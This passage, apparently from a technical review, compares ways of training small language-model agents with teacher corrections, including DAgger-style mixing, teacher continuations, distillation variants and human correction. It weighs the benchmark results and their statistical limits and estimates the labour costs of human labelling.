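| DAgger-style | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

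One point on the held-back tasks is one task, so the scores in the first and third columns are too close to rank the last three methods. On SWE-bench Verified, DAgger-style training beat distillation by about 18 problems with the smaller student and 17 with the larger one. Li and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor margins of error. With 466 problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points from chance alone, although the differences between methods are somewhat more reliable because every method was tested on the same problems. The similar gains for the two students also support the result. Because these models are small, their scores are useful for comparing training methods but don't show what the best agents can do.

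The table's comparison with cloning is uneven because the cloned student trained on 684 successful runs, while the DAgger-style student drew on up to 2,560. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing the 4-billion-parameter student at equal amounts of training data. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger-style training reached 26%. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about the method.

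The student also had less control than the name DAgger implies. The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in every later round. At 60%, only about 1% of runs reach their sixth turn before the teacher has acted. DAgger's proof requires the expert's share to fall below one divided by the number of turns, or 2.5% for a 40-turn task. The experiment therefore supports mixing the two models' turns, but it doesn't test training on states the student reaches alone.

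Li and colleagues then let each trained student work alone on 100 tasks and measured the reverse KL between its token probabilities and the teacher's. With cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. The rise is consistent with the cloned student drifting into states missing from the teacher's runs, but overfitting to a small set of runs could produce the same curve.

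### How long the teacher should stay

The teacher could also act for a few turns and then stop. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this on three kinds of task. It counts everything the teacher generates, including runs that a filter later discards. The student first clones a set of teacher runs. It then attempts the training tasks, and the teacher takes over at a random turn of each attempt.

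HotpotQA asks questions that require several searches, TB-Dev consists of command-line tasks, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. The table shows differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Task and turn limit | Teacher's turns | Compared with one teacher turn | Compared with teacher finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 5 | 3 | +0.5 (0.2 to 0.9) | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
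| TB-Dev, 32 | 3 | +7.8 (0.6 to 15.0) | −0.6 (−6.2 to 5.0) |
| ALFWorld, 50 | 5 | +2.8 (−0.5 to 6.2) | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.9) |

A few turns did better than one in all three tasks, though the ALFWorld interval includes zero. The intervals reflect variation between test tasks, not between training runs. Extra turns add to the teacher cost, although the teacher has to process the student's history in full only once. Going from one turn to three raised the total by 11% on TB-Dev and 44% on HotpotQA, and going from one to five raised it by 31% on ALFWorld.

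This is not quite a comparison with DAgger, because the one-turn version labels only one state in each attempt, whereas DAgger would label every state the student visited. A three-turn continuation supplies up to three times as many labels as the one-turn version, which may explain some of its advantage.

On TB-Dev, three-turn continuations also scored 5.4 points higher than the best model cloned from additional full demonstrations, and used 83% less of the teacher's budget. On ALFWorld, even letting the teacher finish the task gave no clear advantage over the best cloned model.

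Discarding the teacher's failed continuations didn't clearly improve accuracy either. Calling the teacher only for tasks the student had failed was more useful, and cut the cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, this lowered accuracy by about half a point when training used the whole continuation, but accuracy barely fell when training used only the first three turns. This may be because the later turns come from runs in which the teacher was also doing poorly.

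Student prefixes collected only once go out of date as the student trains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, generate new ones throughout training. The current student acts for 5 or 10 turns, the teacher continues for up to 5, and the student trains on the teacher's turns. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 19% to 40%, while on-policy distillation reached 22%. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it rose from 0.1% to 7.5%, while on-policy distillation ended at zero.

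Wang and colleagues argue that a weak student soon reaches states where the teacher's judgement of its tokens is of little use, and that a continuation at least shows what to do next. But their ScienceWorld result for distillation seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got 13.0% from ordinary distillation with student and teacher models of the same sizes and family as Wang and colleagues used. Their teacher also scored higher than Wang and colleagues' teacher, on a different version of the benchmark.

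Zhang and colleagues tested single-turn advice more directly. They stopped the student partway through a task and made two copies of the situation, applying the student's chosen action in one and the teacher's in the other. The student then finished the task in both copies. They looked at the 20% of turns where the student's and teacher's probabilities differed most, since correction should matter most there. Averaged over ScienceWorld and the WebShop shopping site, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%.

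The teacher's action was not necessarily wrong in the harmful cases. In 20.6% of cases, the teacher could usually complete the task after its own action, but the student rarely could. This is AggreVaTe's ridge problem, where the expert chooses an approach that the learner can't carry out. For the billing program, an expert might start by rewriting the order-reading file from scratch, but a weak agent would be worse off with a half-rewritten file. A longer continuation helps by showing the student the remaining steps, though the student still has to be capable of learning them.

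Zhang and colleagues' own remedy lets the student keep choosing the actions during distillation, but gives extra weight to turns where the teacher's action would have rescued it. Averaged over three training runs, success on WebShop rose from 28.0% with ordinary distillation to 45.7%, and success on ScienceWorld rose to 16.6%. Each training step took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, because the student has to play out the selected turns twice, once with its own action and once with the teacher's.

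### People correcting agents

In all these experiments the expert is another model. Lauffer and colleagues suggest human experts only as an extension. No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to give the cost and scale of having people take over language agents partway through their runs.

The closest case to DAgger is *SecAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to operate mobile phones. People check each step of recorded runs, some performed by agents and some by humans. At the first wrong step, they supply the correct action and mark where on the screen it belongs. The developers then retrain a helper agent on all the data collected so far and use it to collect the next batch. This is DAgger's loop with one correction per run. But the developers discard everything after the first error, so the agent gets no practice in recovering from mistakes, such as getting back after opening the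 wrong menu.

Other developers have people demonstrate whole tasks. For *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026), people used real devices to complete tasks that automated attempts had repeatedly failed. This directs human effort to where the agent is weak, but the person starts each task from the beginning, so the recording doesn't include the states where the agent got stuck. *OpenCUA* (2025), which collects recordings of people using computers, criticises earlier projects for requiring recordings without mistakes, because this limits an agent's ability to notice and recover from errors.

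*Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) calls manual annotation of such runs tedious and extremely costly, but the number of turns alone does not make it impossible. If people did the teacher's job in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and each of the 2,560 runs had 30 turns, labelling would take 1,280 hours at one minute a label. At five minutes a label, it would take 6,400 hours, or a little over three years of one person's work, compared with 214 years for labelling every token in Thinking Machines' run. The five-minute estimate may be more realistic, because a programmer who joins at turn 20 first has to find out what the agent has done to the program.
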